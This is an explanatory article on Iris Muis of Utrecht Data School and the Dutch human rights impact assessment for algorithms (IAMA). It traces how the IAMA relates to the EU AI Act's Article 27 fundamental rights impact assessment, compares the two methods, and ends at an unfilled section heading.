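# Iris Muis on fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act

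## Article 27, the Dutch assessment and Muis's part in it

Iris Muis is a data ethics specialist at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She leads the team at Data School, a research and teaching platform that studies how data and algorithms affect society. With three colleagues she wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), a method Dutch public bodies use to assess how an algorithm may affect human rights. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. From 2 December 2027, its Article 27 will require public bodies and some companies to carry out a similar assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), before they start using certain AI systems. "Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for the rights in its Charter, such as non-discrimination, the protection of personal data and a fair trial.

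Muis took a bachelor's degree in law and then a master's in Conflict Studies and Human Rights, according to an interview that the Centre for Digital Humanities at Utrecht published in November 2022. During her master's, she became interested in digitisation as a global development in which power plays a large role. She has worked at Data School since 2015 and became its team leader in September 2022. Her formal post is knowledge valorisation officer, which in Dutch universities means someone who puts research to use outside the university.

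Her views on Article 27 matter mainly because of that practical work. No organisation has yet had to complete a FRIA under the Act, so how one works in practice can only be learned from earlier instruments, and Muis has spent years working with one of them. CPDP's *Introducing FRAIA*, a description of a conference workshop, credits her with more than 20 training sessions for over 500 professionals in two years. It also says that the workshop's trainers, Muis and her colleague Julia Straatman, had guided more than 20 assessments at government institutions.

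She also has a stake in the IAMA's success. Schäfer, van Es and Muis (2023) explain in *Investigating the Datafied Society* that Data School develops products and services that help pay for its research, and they name the IAMA and its training courses among the results. They add that university funding covers some basic costs, so Data School can turn projects down. This is a fair answer to the concern that it depends on clients, but Muis is still not a neutral judge of her own instrument.

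### Where the IAMA came from

In the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to pay back their childcare benefits, which left many of them deep in debt. Officials used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which claims to check, and it treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025), the scandal showed how far-reaching the consequences of digital systems can be.

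Muis pointed to the same scandal when the Centre for Digital Humanities asked her what the IAMA was for. She said that government bodies were using more and more algorithms and that someone needed to keep a better watch on them. In 2020 the Ministry of the Interior put out a general request for an AI impact assessment. Muis wrote a proposal with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a co-founder of Data School; Janneke Gerards, a law professor who specialises in fundamental rights; and Arthur Vankan, a consultant on digital technology. The ministry chose their proposal, and the four wrote version 1, which appeared in 2021.

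Data School already had the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a framework that guides project teams through a discussion of the ethical questions in their data projects. In the interview, Muis dates its beginnings to 2015, while the chapter she wrote with Schäfer and van Es dates the start of the work with municipal data analysts to 2016. According to that chapter, municipalities wanted to be more aware of the ethical issues in their data projects, and to be able to show councillors and the public how they had weighed them. Muis said the IAMA came together quickly because of this experience. Once a prototype was ready, the team spent four months testing it intensively with several government organisations.

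According to AoIR's *Workshop Fundamental Rights & Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2024), a notice on a mailing list for internet researchers, the IAMA takes users through the decision to buy or develop an algorithm, the data and the model, the system's implementation and governance, and possible breaches of fundamental rights. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* lists the core questions for the last part: which rights the algorithm infringes, how likely that is, how severely it would affect an individual, and whether the impact is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose. FRAIA, the English name for the Dutch IAMA, is easily confused with FRIA, the assessment required by EU law.

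Uptake in the Netherlands was fast, at least on paper. By the time of the 2022 interview, the House of Representatives had passed a motion to make the IAMA mandatory for all government algorithms, though such a motion is a political demand on the government and is not legally binding. Muis reported in *FRAIA*, the slides for a talk she gave in July 2024, that more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made the IAMA their standard for high-risk and medium-risk algorithms.

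### What Article 27 requires

The AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If a software company sells a city a program that ranks job applicants, and the city uses it to hire staff, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer, so the city must carry out the FRIA.

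The duty applies only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act places under strict requirements. Article 27 covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires bodies governed by public law, and private entities that provide public services, to carry out a FRIA for their high-risk systems. Other private companies must do so only when they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The article exempts systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. The city in the example above must therefore carry out a FRIA for its hiring software, while an ordinary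 private employer with the same software need not, even though applicants face much the same risks with both.

Paragraph 1 sets out what the assessment must contain:

- (a) a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with the purpose the provider intended;
- (b) the period of time over which the deployer intends to use the system, and how often;
- (c) the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect in the specific context;
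- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply;
- (e) a description of how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use;
- (f) the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

Three of the six elements, (a), (d) and (e), depend on the provider's documentation of the system. If that documentation is thin or vague, even a conscientious deployer will struggle to produce a good FRIA.

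The deployer has to finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on a FRIA it has done before, or on an existing assessment by the provider. If the deployer "considers" during use that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. Because this duty depends on the deployer's own judgement and the article sets no fixed interval for updates, an organisation that doesn't review its assessment may not notice that it needs updating.

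After the assessment, the deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. It does so by submitting a completed template. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, has to develop this template, which existed only as a draft in November 2026. Deployers may be exempt from notifying only where an authority has, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allowed a system onto the market without the usual checks. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the regulator's approval.

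Many deployers will already know the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires when the processing of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. A FRIA overlaps with a DPIA but can be necessary even when a system handles no personal data. In Chair AI Regulation's *The FRIA in EU AI Act*, a summary of a 2026 journal article, the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis gives the example of AI-driven surveillance that affects freedom of assembly.

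The original Article 27 said only that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, replaced that sentence. A deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. Karathanasis describes this cross-referencing as mandatory, but the new text says that the deployer "may" do it. The AI Office must offer the option in its template where relevant.

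The Digital Omnibus also moved the duty's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so older accounts, including CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) and several Dutch reports of 2026, give the earlier date. Lawmakers delayed it because technical standards and national regulators were not ready in time. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from November 2026, confirms the new date for deployers. Industry had pressed for more than a delay, and according to Karathanasis, the FRIA survived an attempt to scrap it entirely.

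### What Muis has said about it

Muis has said little about Article 27 in her own name. Her most direct statement is in the 2022 interview, when the AI Act was still a draft and she had just returned from presenting the IAMA with Schäfer at the European Parliament. She expected the law to include a human rights impact assessment and said she would be glad to see the IAMA used in it. More generally, she said that organisations turn to algorithms to work more efficiently and hire fewer people, but "if you use technology, you also have a responsibility".

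Her later appearances are mostly conference sessions. In 2023 she sat on a panel about the coming Act at Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a yearly conference in Brussels. The Centre for Digital Humanities' *Data School participates in Responsible AI Panel at CPDP Conference in Brussels* (2023) reports that she spoke about Data School's work with Dutch public administrations and its two assessments, DEDA and the IAMA. At the 2024 conference she moderated a panel on AI and public values, while Straatman and Lysa Ngouateu ran the workshop on the IAMA. According to the Centre's *Blog post* (2024), the Data School team as a whole hoped to influence how Article 27 works in practice.

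The slides of July 2024 are the best written evidence of what she herself has told an audience. She presented them at a webinar on AI and the judiciary, where the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, allotted 20 minutes to the IAMA. One slide, headed "FRAIA and the AI Act", reproduces the opening of the duty without comment. The text comes from a draft, although the Act had been adopted three weeks earlier. It is numbered 29(a) and cites items (b) and (d) in the Annex III list, where the final law has (b) and (c). She may have said more about the slide aloud. Elsewhere in the talk she listed obstacles to carrying out an IAMA: too little knowledge and experience, gaps in responsibility, uncertainty over what counts as a high-risk algorithm, and the time an assessment takes. Those remarks are about the Dutch instrument, so applying them to Article 27 is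 an inference, though a reasonable one.

In 2025 she and Straatman hosted the CPDP workshop on the IAMA, which covered the instrument's relationship to Article 27. That November she was due to speak at the Georgian conference DataFest (2025) on algorithmic discrimination and how human rights assessments can prevent it. This talk, her latest known on the subject, came before the Digital Omnibus became law and a year before the Commission published its draft template. She is not known to have commented publicly on either.

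The fuller material is all joint work. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 15 IAMAs at Dutch government organisations. Utrecht University credits the Dutch edition to Muis and Straatman only, but the English report names seven authors, five from Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of IT specialists within the Dutch government. Muis, Straatman and Bart Kamphorst returned to 15 assessments in a journal article, which the Centre for Digital Humanities announced in April 2025 (*New publication on Responsible AI by Data School*). The newest document is version 2 of the IAMA, which Utrecht University and the research firm Dialogic developed for the Interior Ministry. Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) says organisations can use it to meet the FRIA duty.

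## Whether the Dutch assessment was the model for Article 27

DataFest's *Iris Muis* (2025), the speaker biography for her talk in Georgia, makes the boldest claim about the IAMA's influence. It says the IAMA is "now included in the EU AI Act as Article 27". The biography is unsigned, so Muis may not have written it. Read literally, the claim is false, because Article 27 neither mentions the IAMA nor contains its questionnaire.

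The IAMA may still have influenced Article 27 by giving EU lawmakers the idea for the duty, showing them that it was workable, or supplying some of the wording. Campaigners used the IAMA to argue that governments would accept such a duty, and Muis thought it helped the Greens in the negotiations. But nobody has shown that the idea came from the IAMA, and much of the wording can be traced to other texts.

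### The idea of a mandatory assessment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a few months before the IAMA came out. Its proposal did not require organisations that use AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, credits the European Parliament with adding that duty. He traces it to human rights impact assessments and data protection assessments, both older than the IAMA.

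In November 2021 a coalition of civil society organisations published a joint statement on the Act. It was signed by 123 organisations, according to *Civil society reacts to European Parliament AI Act draft Report* (2022) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of groups that campaign for rights online. The coalition wanted users of any high-risk AI system to carry out a FRIA before deploying it, according to eucrim's *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA*.

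EDRi and eight other organisations also drafted the legal text they wanted. In EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), they argued that a provider cannot fully assess a system's impact in advance, because much of the risk comes from how and why somebody uses it. For example, a company that sells fraud-detection software can test its accuracy, but it doesn't know which families a tax office will use it to investigate. This argument for the duty does not depend on the Dutch experience.

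By the summer of 2022, several political groups in the Parliament wanted the Act to include a FRIA. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports a committee debate of 30 June on about 3,000 proposed amendments to the Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on it, called the FRIA "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal".

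The Greens had already drafted a complete clause. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*, which records the German Green MEP's work on the Act, includes Amendment 1671 of 13 June 2022. The amendment would have added an "Article 9a" requiring deployers to publish a FRIA with at least ten elements before using a high-risk system.

Given these dates, the IAMA could still have influenced the idea. It had been public for some months when the coalition issued its statement, and at least one of the organisations behind the draft text knew about it. But the campaigners had their own reason for wanting the duty and could build on older kinds of assessment, so the IAMA was at most one influence among several.

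### The IAMA as an argument that it could be done

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) certainly knew the IAMA. Its *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* argued that member states had "demonstrated willingness" to put similar obligations on users of AI, and gave the IAMA and a German study on discrimination by AI in the public sector as examples. This is the clearest known case of someone using the Dutch instrument to argue for what became Article 27.

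A vote in the Dutch House of Representatives strengthened the argument. *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), adopted on 5 April 2022, asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before algorithms are used to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to have the results made public where possible. A week later, ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022) welcomed the vote and called for the same duty across the EU.

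"Precedent" was too strong a word for the motion, which only "requests" (*verzoekt*) that the government make the assessment compulsory and so put no duty on any municipality or ministry. Fourteen months later, after a debate on 13 June 2023, the House backed another motion, by Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), asking central government to carry out an IAMA for every new high-risk algorithm and to list each one in the Algorithm Register, the public record of algorithms that Dutch government bodies use. According to the 2023 motion, the register and the IAMA were both still little used.

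The Dutch government chose an internal agreement instead of a law. According to its letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch Senate, central government agreed in 2022 to map the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, in anticipation of the AI Act. Officials may use the IAMA "or a comparable instrument" for this. In the letter, the government identifies the AI Act as the source of the legal obligation. The Netherlands therefore had no legal duty for the EU to copy, only a published method and a parliament that wanted such a duty.

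Muis and Schäfer spoke in Brussels in November 2022 at "Fundamental Rights in the AI Act", an event held by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the group from the Dutch green party GroenLinks, had invited them. According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*, they explained what the IAMA is and how organisations can use it, speaking also for their co-authors Gerards and Vankan. The other speakers included Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, and Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister. The Czech Republic then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states and had to agree the law with the Parliament, so the event may have reached people outside the Greens.

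The university's article describes the talk as "inspiration" for an assessment that the Act would "likely feature" anyway. This claim is much more modest than the one in the speaker biography, and it fits the dates better, since the Greens had tabled their own clause five months earlier.

In her interview with the Centre for Digital Humanities that month, Muis said that the Greens had organised the event to collect input for the negotiations, and that the IAMA's success in the Netherlands gave them "more negotiating power". At the time, she only hoped that the Act would use the IAMA.

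Her point about bargaining is plausible. Opponents of a new duty can object that nobody knows how to carry it out, and the Greens could answer with a working method from a member state whose parliament wanted it made compulsory. There was also time for this to influence the Parliament, which did not adopt its position until June 2023. But Muis was describing what her hosts might achieve, and no negotiator is known to have credited the IAMA with changing a vote or a line of the text. The success she had in mind was mostly political. When the interviewer asked where the IAMA stood, she cited the 2022 motion as proof of its impact, but the 2023 motion shows that little had changed in practice by then.

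### Where the wording came from

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with the FRIA clause now numbered Article 29a. Two phrases in that clause, as recorded in the European Parliament's official *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), match earlier drafts word for word. One is in the Greens' amendment, which asked deployers to describe their governance, "including human oversight, complaint-handling and redress". The other is in the text by EDRi and its partners, which provided for outside bodies to be told about the assessment "with a view to receiving input into the impact assessment".

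No similar match with the IAMA is known. The amendment shared one element with the core of the Dutch method, a judgement on whether the system's use is necessary and proportionate. The Parliament left this judgement out of the list in Article 29a, and the final law does not include it either.

| | Greens' amendment, June 2022 | Parliament's Article 29a, June 2023 | Final Article 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
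| Who must assess | All deployers of high-risk systems | All deployers, except for critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, except for critical infrastructure |
| Necessity and proportionality | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Effect on the environment | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Consulting affected groups | Required | Required as far as possible, except for smaller firms | Not required |
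| If the deployer finds no way to reduce the risks | It may not use the system | It may not use the system and must inform the provider and the regulator | No rule |
| Publication | The assessment itself | A summary, for public authorities and some large companies | Not required by the article itself |

The largest cuts came in the final negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Supporters of the clause had anticipated this risk. In August 2023 the law firm AWO (2023) argued in a legal opinion for the campaign group Avaaz that a FRIA would add to existing data protection assessments and that the Act's duties on providers could not replace it. In September, Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani (2023) published an appeal for a strong FRIA in the Act in *Norma UE su AI, “appello urgente per una solida valutazione d’impatto”*. The appeal had 100 signatories, and by the end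 of the month more than 150 professors had joined it. ANSA (2023) reports that they wanted the duty to cover both public and private institutions. In October Amnesty International (2023) and other organisations urged the Parliament's negotiators to resist attempts to weaken the duty.

Mantelero therefore wrote his history of the clause as someone who had campaigned for it. He also proposes his own FRIA template, so he has some interest in how much credit rival methods receive. Still, the legislative documents support his main point, that the duty began in the Parliament and the negotiations narrowed it. He treats the Dutch assessment as one possible model for carrying out a FRIA and has doubts about how well it fits.

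The appeals at most helped to keep the duty in the Act, because the final article drops most private companies and the requirement to consult. As a result, Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, the same users the IAMA was written for. This resemblance is not evidence that the IAMA was the model, because it came from a late compromise. The Greens and the Parliament had both wanted to cover private deployers as well.

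On her July 2024 slides, Muis used the outdated number 29(a), from the Parliament's Article 29a, but quoted the narrowed version of the text. She did not claim on the slide that the duty came from the IAMA.

Later Dutch documents also treat the IAMA and the FRIA as separate. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated completed IAMAs for the Interior Ministry, write that organisations could use the IAMA for a FRIA "in adapted form". According to their summary, the 2024 report that Muis co-wrote on 15 IAMAs recommended looking into how to bring the IAMA into line with the FRIA. The 2026 revision of the IAMA then did this, and none of that work would have been necessary if the IAMA had simply become Article 27.

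### How far the IAMA has spread

The number of organisations that use the IAMA matters if its value to lawmakers was as proof that such an assessment can work. Muis gave the best-known figure, more than 20 Dutch government organisations, in her July 2024 slides. She added that the Interior Ministry and the Ministry of Justice and Security were pushing its use. The cases ranged from purchased AI to simple algorithms that organisations had built themselves.

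No public list of the 20 organisations is known, so the number is hard to check. There is less evidence of completed assessments than the number might suggest. For the evaluation by Blijden and colleagues, the Interior Ministry invited dozens of organisations to share their completed IAMAs. Five responded, with ten assessments between them. Taking part was voluntary, and some organisations may have preferred not to share theirs, so this is not a count of all IAMAs. The small number doesn't contradict Muis, because an organisation can adopt the IAMA as its standard but rarely complete one. That would also explain why the 2023 motion called the IAMA little used a year before her talk.

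Muis also listed Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy as "other European countries that use FRAIA". Her slide names no organisation or project in any of them, and no independent confirmation is known. "Use" could mean anything from a ministry adopting the method to a single team trying the English translation. Even if all four had taken it up officially, a list from July 2024 could not show that their experience influenced the Act, which the EU had adopted the month before.

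## How the two assessments compare in scope and method

Version 2 of the IAMA covers all six elements of Article 27. It also applies to many algorithms that the AI Act does not regulate, and project teams using it must decide whether an algorithm's effect on people's rights is justified. A deployer that only works through the six elements could describe a serious risk in detail without saying whether it is acceptable.

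Muis wrote version 2 with Janneke Gerards, Julia Straatman, Arthur Vankan and Max Boiten. It appeared in February 2026 as a questionnaire with a separate explanatory document. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) state in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* that they aligned the method with Article 27 and put an icon next to each question that corresponds to one of its requirements.

### Which systems each assessment covers

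Article 27 applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The IAMA is not limited to AI systems. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, describe a fraud check that flags a file for investigation if the person's paperwork contained more than three errors in the past year. An expert wrote this rule and the software only applies it, so the check is probably not an AI system under the Act. A program that learned a similar rule from old fraud cases would be one. People whose files are flagged are in the same position either way, but only the program that learned its rule could require a FRIA.

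The IAMA's scope depends on the algorithm's effect. Gerards and colleagues recommend it for high-risk AI systems and for any "impactful" algorithm, meaning one that has direct legal consequences for people or organisations, or that influences how the government categorises them.

The team also has to look beyond the software, at its purpose, the organisation around it and the decisions that follow from its output. This includes problems that existed before anyone introduced the algorithm. The explanatory document gives the example of scan cars, which Dutch municipalities use to check parked vehicles. The cars could not recognise a disabled parking card behind a windscreen, so card holders had to register their number plates in a separate database. Each municipality has its own database and rules, which is a heavy burden for disabled people who drive to several towns. A test of how well the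 cars read number plates would not reveal this burden. The IAMA includes a question about such side effects (3.1.5), while Article 27 requires a description of the deployer's process but does not separately require a description of how that process affects others.

Article 27 is broader than the IAMA in some respects. It applies to some private lenders and insurers, while parts of the IAMA only make sense for a public body. Question 1.3.2, for example, is about whether the algorithm serves a statutory task, so an insurer setting life insurance premiums would have to skip or adapt it. Article 27 also requires organisations to notify the regulator at the end of the assessment, a step no IAMA question covers. The IAMA also has no question that establishes whether Article 27 applies to the organisation. Question 4.2.1 only determines whether the system is high-risk, and some high-risk systems,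 such as those that help run the water supply, are exempt from the FRIA.

### Where the IAMA answers Article 27

The explanatory document has notes on Article 27 under five subsections of the questionnaire. They lead to the following match:

| Element of Article 27 | IAMA questions | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process and intended purpose | 1.1.2, 3.1.1 | The goal, the process around the algorithm and the decisions based on its output |
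| (b) Period and frequency | 3.1.2, 3.1.3 | When, for how long and how often the organisation will use it |
| (c) People and groups affected | 3.5.1 | Who may feel the effects |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | 3.5.2 | Risks and disadvantages for those people |
| (e) Human oversight | 3.2.1 to 3.2.3 | The role of staff, whether they can depart from the output, and whether they know enough to do so |
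| (f) Response, governance and complaints | 3.4.1 to 3.4.3 | How the organisation monitors the algorithm and corrects it, and how staff and the public can report problems |

Some answers need extra work before they satisfy the law. For element (a), Gerards and colleagues point out that the deployer must also show how its process prevents use of the system for other purposes. Element (f) includes internal governance, so deployers should also use their answers from subsection 1.4 of the IAMA, which asks who is responsible for what but has no note on Article 27. Question 3.5.2, on harm, mistakenly refers the team to the public values listed under 1.2.1, which are those the algorithm may serve. The values it may damage are under 1.2.2.

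Part 2 of the IAMA, on the technology, has notes on the AI Act but none on Article 27. According to these notes, an organisation that buys an AI system should request the provider's instructions for use, which should cover the context the model was trained for and possible bias. The deployer needs this information for element (d).

Part 4, on human rights, gives the IAMA its name but has no note on Article 27, so it is not tied to any of the six elements. It may still be necessary for the duty as a whole, which the European Commission describes as an assessment of "the impact on fundamental rights". A list of harms is not quite the same thing. If a hiring program rejects older applicants more often, the harm is a lost chance of a job, but the right at stake is equal treatment. EU law has rules on when an employer may treat people differently because of their age, and a deployer that records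 only the harm may never check them.

### What the team examines before it gets to rights

Several early questions in the IAMA can end a project. The team stops if the AI Act prohibits the system, or if the algorithm will interfere in people's lives and no law clearly gives the organisation the task it wants the algorithm to perform. An algorithm that only supports internal processes and has no direct impact on people does not need such a legal basis. According to the explanatory document, an organisation may not use an algorithm if it cannot properly assign responsibility for it.

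Part 2 then deals with the quality of the algorithm and its data. The team chooses how to measure quality and decides in advance what result is good enough. Gerards and colleagues explain why overall accuracy can mislead, using the example of an algorithm that detects a fatal disease. Even if it is right 99% of the time, it may tell dying people that nothing is wrong, so missed cases should count for more than false alarms. They also advise teams to think about errors before launch, because staff often can't see them later. If an algorithm selects which files an official reviews, the official never sees the files it wrongly left out. (Teams should be careful with the document's table of error types, which swaps the labels "false positive" and "false negative" compared with the list below it.)

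Article 27 has no element on accuracy or training data. The Act partly fills this gap by making the provider of a high-risk system responsible for both, but a provider cannot test the system on every population its customers will use it on. Question 2.2B.3 of the IAMA addresses this by having the team compare the training data with the data the algorithm will handle in practice.

### How the rights test works

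Part 4 begins with a brainstorm about which rights the algorithm could harm or help. The team then narrows the list to those the algorithm will realistically affect. Three are almost always relevant: equal treatment, the protection of personal data, and procedural rights, including good administration. The explanatory document suggests adding one or two others that fit the policy area, such as freedom of expression for an algorithm that searches social media for calls to riot.

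A lawyer next checks whether legislation or case law already settles the matter. If so, the team applies that law and moves on to the final part.

If the law leaves the question open, the team grades the interference as serious, medium or light, based on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it. Gerards and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses data about people's sexual behaviour to decide whether they may donate blood. This interference is serious because sexual identity is close to the core of the right to privacy and anyone the algorithm rejects cannot donate at all. An app that suggests quiet cycling routes interferes only lightly, because the choice of a route is far from that core and the cyclist can ignore the advice. A minor restriction of a very important aspect will often count as medium. Unequal treatment based on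 a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, is almost always serious.

The grade determines how strong the case for the algorithm has to be. If the interference is light, the team can accept considerable uncertainty about whether the algorithm will work and needs only a limited search for alternatives. If the interference is serious, the team has to research the expected effectiveness thoroughly and show that no realistic, less intrusive option exists. For example, if a reliable laboratory test could detect infected blood, the test would be better even at a somewhat higher cost. If the team concludes that using the algorithm is not reasonable, it has to rethink its plan.

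In Part 5, the team weighs all the interests that the algorithm serves against all those it harms. It then writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. A senior official or politician makes the decision and must knowingly accept or reject any risks that remain.

Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can do this weighing fully rationally, because interests such as cost savings and privacy are so hard to compare. This is a weakness, because the people weighing the organisation's savings against other people's rights often work for that organisation. The questions on effectiveness and necessity offer some protection, since an algorithm that fails them should not reach this stage. But the team skips those questions when it finds that existing law has settled the matter.

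Article 27 does not list a proportionality test, but Article 52 of the EU Charter requires one when national authorities implement EU law. Any limit they place on a right must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. An authority can therefore complete every element of a FRIA and still be using the system unlawfully.

### Rating the risk to each right

Alessandro Mantelero, the Turin law professor who campaigned for a strong FRIA, sets out another method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). He prepared the note for the European Commission's research department in May 2026, for use by scientists applying for EU research money. The note is not official EU guidance, but he presents the method as aligned with the AI Act.

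Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains that researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. They base the rating on the likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its severity and the difficulty of putting it right. The method does not use numerical scores or average across rights, so low risks to other rights cannot mask a very high risk to one.

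The two methods can give different results when an algorithm does a little harm to a lot of people. Suppose a system slightly delays a million benefit payments. The number of people affected would raise Mantelero's rating, but it doesn't directly affect the IAMA's grade, which depends on the importance of the right and how far the algorithm restricts it. An IAMA team would have to bring up that number in its discussion of the impact on society or in the final weighing.

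A risk rating also doesn't show whether the risk is worth taking. A system that keeps infected blood out of hospitals and one that saves a clerk ten minutes a day could both pose a high risk to privacy. The IAMA's questions on effectiveness and necessity would distinguish between them. A deployer could sensibly use Mantelero's factors to describe the "specific risks of harm" in element (d) and the IAMA to decide whether to go ahead.

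Mantelero also warns against relying on a DPIA to cover other rights. Rijo reports that Mantelero found that people carrying out DPIAs pay limited attention to anything other than data protection. The Digital Omnibus now lets deployers copy parts of a DPIA into the FRIA, so the FRIA could have the same gap. In an IAMA, the team pauses to carry out a DPIA if one is required, adds the main answers to the IAMA, and still has to examine the other rights it has identified.

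### An example from the courts

In her July 2024 slides, Muis mentioned a tool that helps paralegals prepare cases for a judge. An IAMA carried out before version 2 existed found the tool low risk. It could still be a high-risk system under the AI Act, because that legal category depends mainly on what a system is for.

Point 8 of Annex III includes AI systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers systems used on the authority's behalf, so it makes little difference whether a paralegal or the judge operates the tool. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only carries out a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider has to document why its system qualifies for the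 exemption, and a court that builds its own tool is the provider.

If the tool only puts documents in date order, the exemption should apply. The case for exemption is much weaker if the tool summarises evidence or selects earlier judgments, because a judge who relies on the paralegal's memo may never notice what the tool left out. A low-risk finding in an IAMA could support the claim, but it would not replace the legal test.

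Suppose a court wants a tool that summarises case files in benefits disputes, and the tool does not qualify for the exemption. The answers below are invented to illustrate what each assessment would record.

| Subject | Under Article 27 | Added by the IAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and use | Paralegals use the summary to write a memo for the judge, daily for two years | The goal is to cut preparation time by a fifth, and the law gives the court the task of deciding these cases |
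| People and harm | The summary may omit an argument, especially from people who write poor Dutch | Paralegals may lose the skill of analysing a file themselves |
| Oversight | The paralegal reads the full file and corrects the summary | No major addition |
| If things go wrong | The court suspends the tool, and parties can complain to the registry | The court has an exit plan for returning to manual work |
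| Quality | No separate element | The court tests the tool on 200 old files and sets a limit for missed arguments |
| Rights | No separate list of rights | The right to a fair trial and equal treatment, with a medium interference |
| Effectiveness and necessity | No separate element | Short files do not need a summary, so the court uses the tool only for long ones |
| Outcome | The court notifies the regulator | The team advises using the tool under these conditions, and the court's management decides |

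The interference is medium because being heard by a judge is close to the core of a fair trial, but the paralegal's check keeps the tool's influence small. The real tool may have done less than this one. Its team may also have concluded, as the IAMA allows, that the safeguards left no real interference with any right.

### What the Commission's template changes

The European Commission published a draft of the official FRIA template on 16 November 2026. The AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The notice should help organisations determine whether Article 27 applies to them, a question the IAMA does not address.

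The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems, and they had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. The office plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

The Commission says deployers "will need to use" the final template to prepare their FRIA. Article 27 supports this at least for the notification, since it requires deployers to submit the completed template to the regulator. A Dutch municipality therefore can't submit an IAMA instead, but it can use the IAMA to do the analysis and then transfer the answers to the template.

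Dialogic is right, in that limited sense, that organisations can use the IAMA to meet the FRIA duty. Gerards and colleagues took the six elements from Article 27 because no official template existed when they wrote version 2. The draft template follows the same elements, so most IAMA answers should fit it, although individual questions may have no counterpart. Gerards and colleagues say that nobody needs to revise an IAMA completed with version 1, but they brought only version 2 into line with Article 27. A deployer that wants to reuse an older IAMA for a FRIA should therefore first check it against all six elements.

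It is less clear whether a member state could make the full IAMA compulsory. The AI Act is meant to create one set of rules for the whole EU, and according to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. A Dutch law that required every bank to complete an IAMA before using AI to score credit applications could conflict with that aim. This objection is weaker when a state sets rules for its own ministries and municipalities, which have to respect proportionality anyway and could use the IAMA to document that they have done so. The Act gives no reason to object to a compulsory IAMA for simple rule-based algorithms that fall outside its definition of AI.

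## What makes an assessment meaningful, and what practice shows

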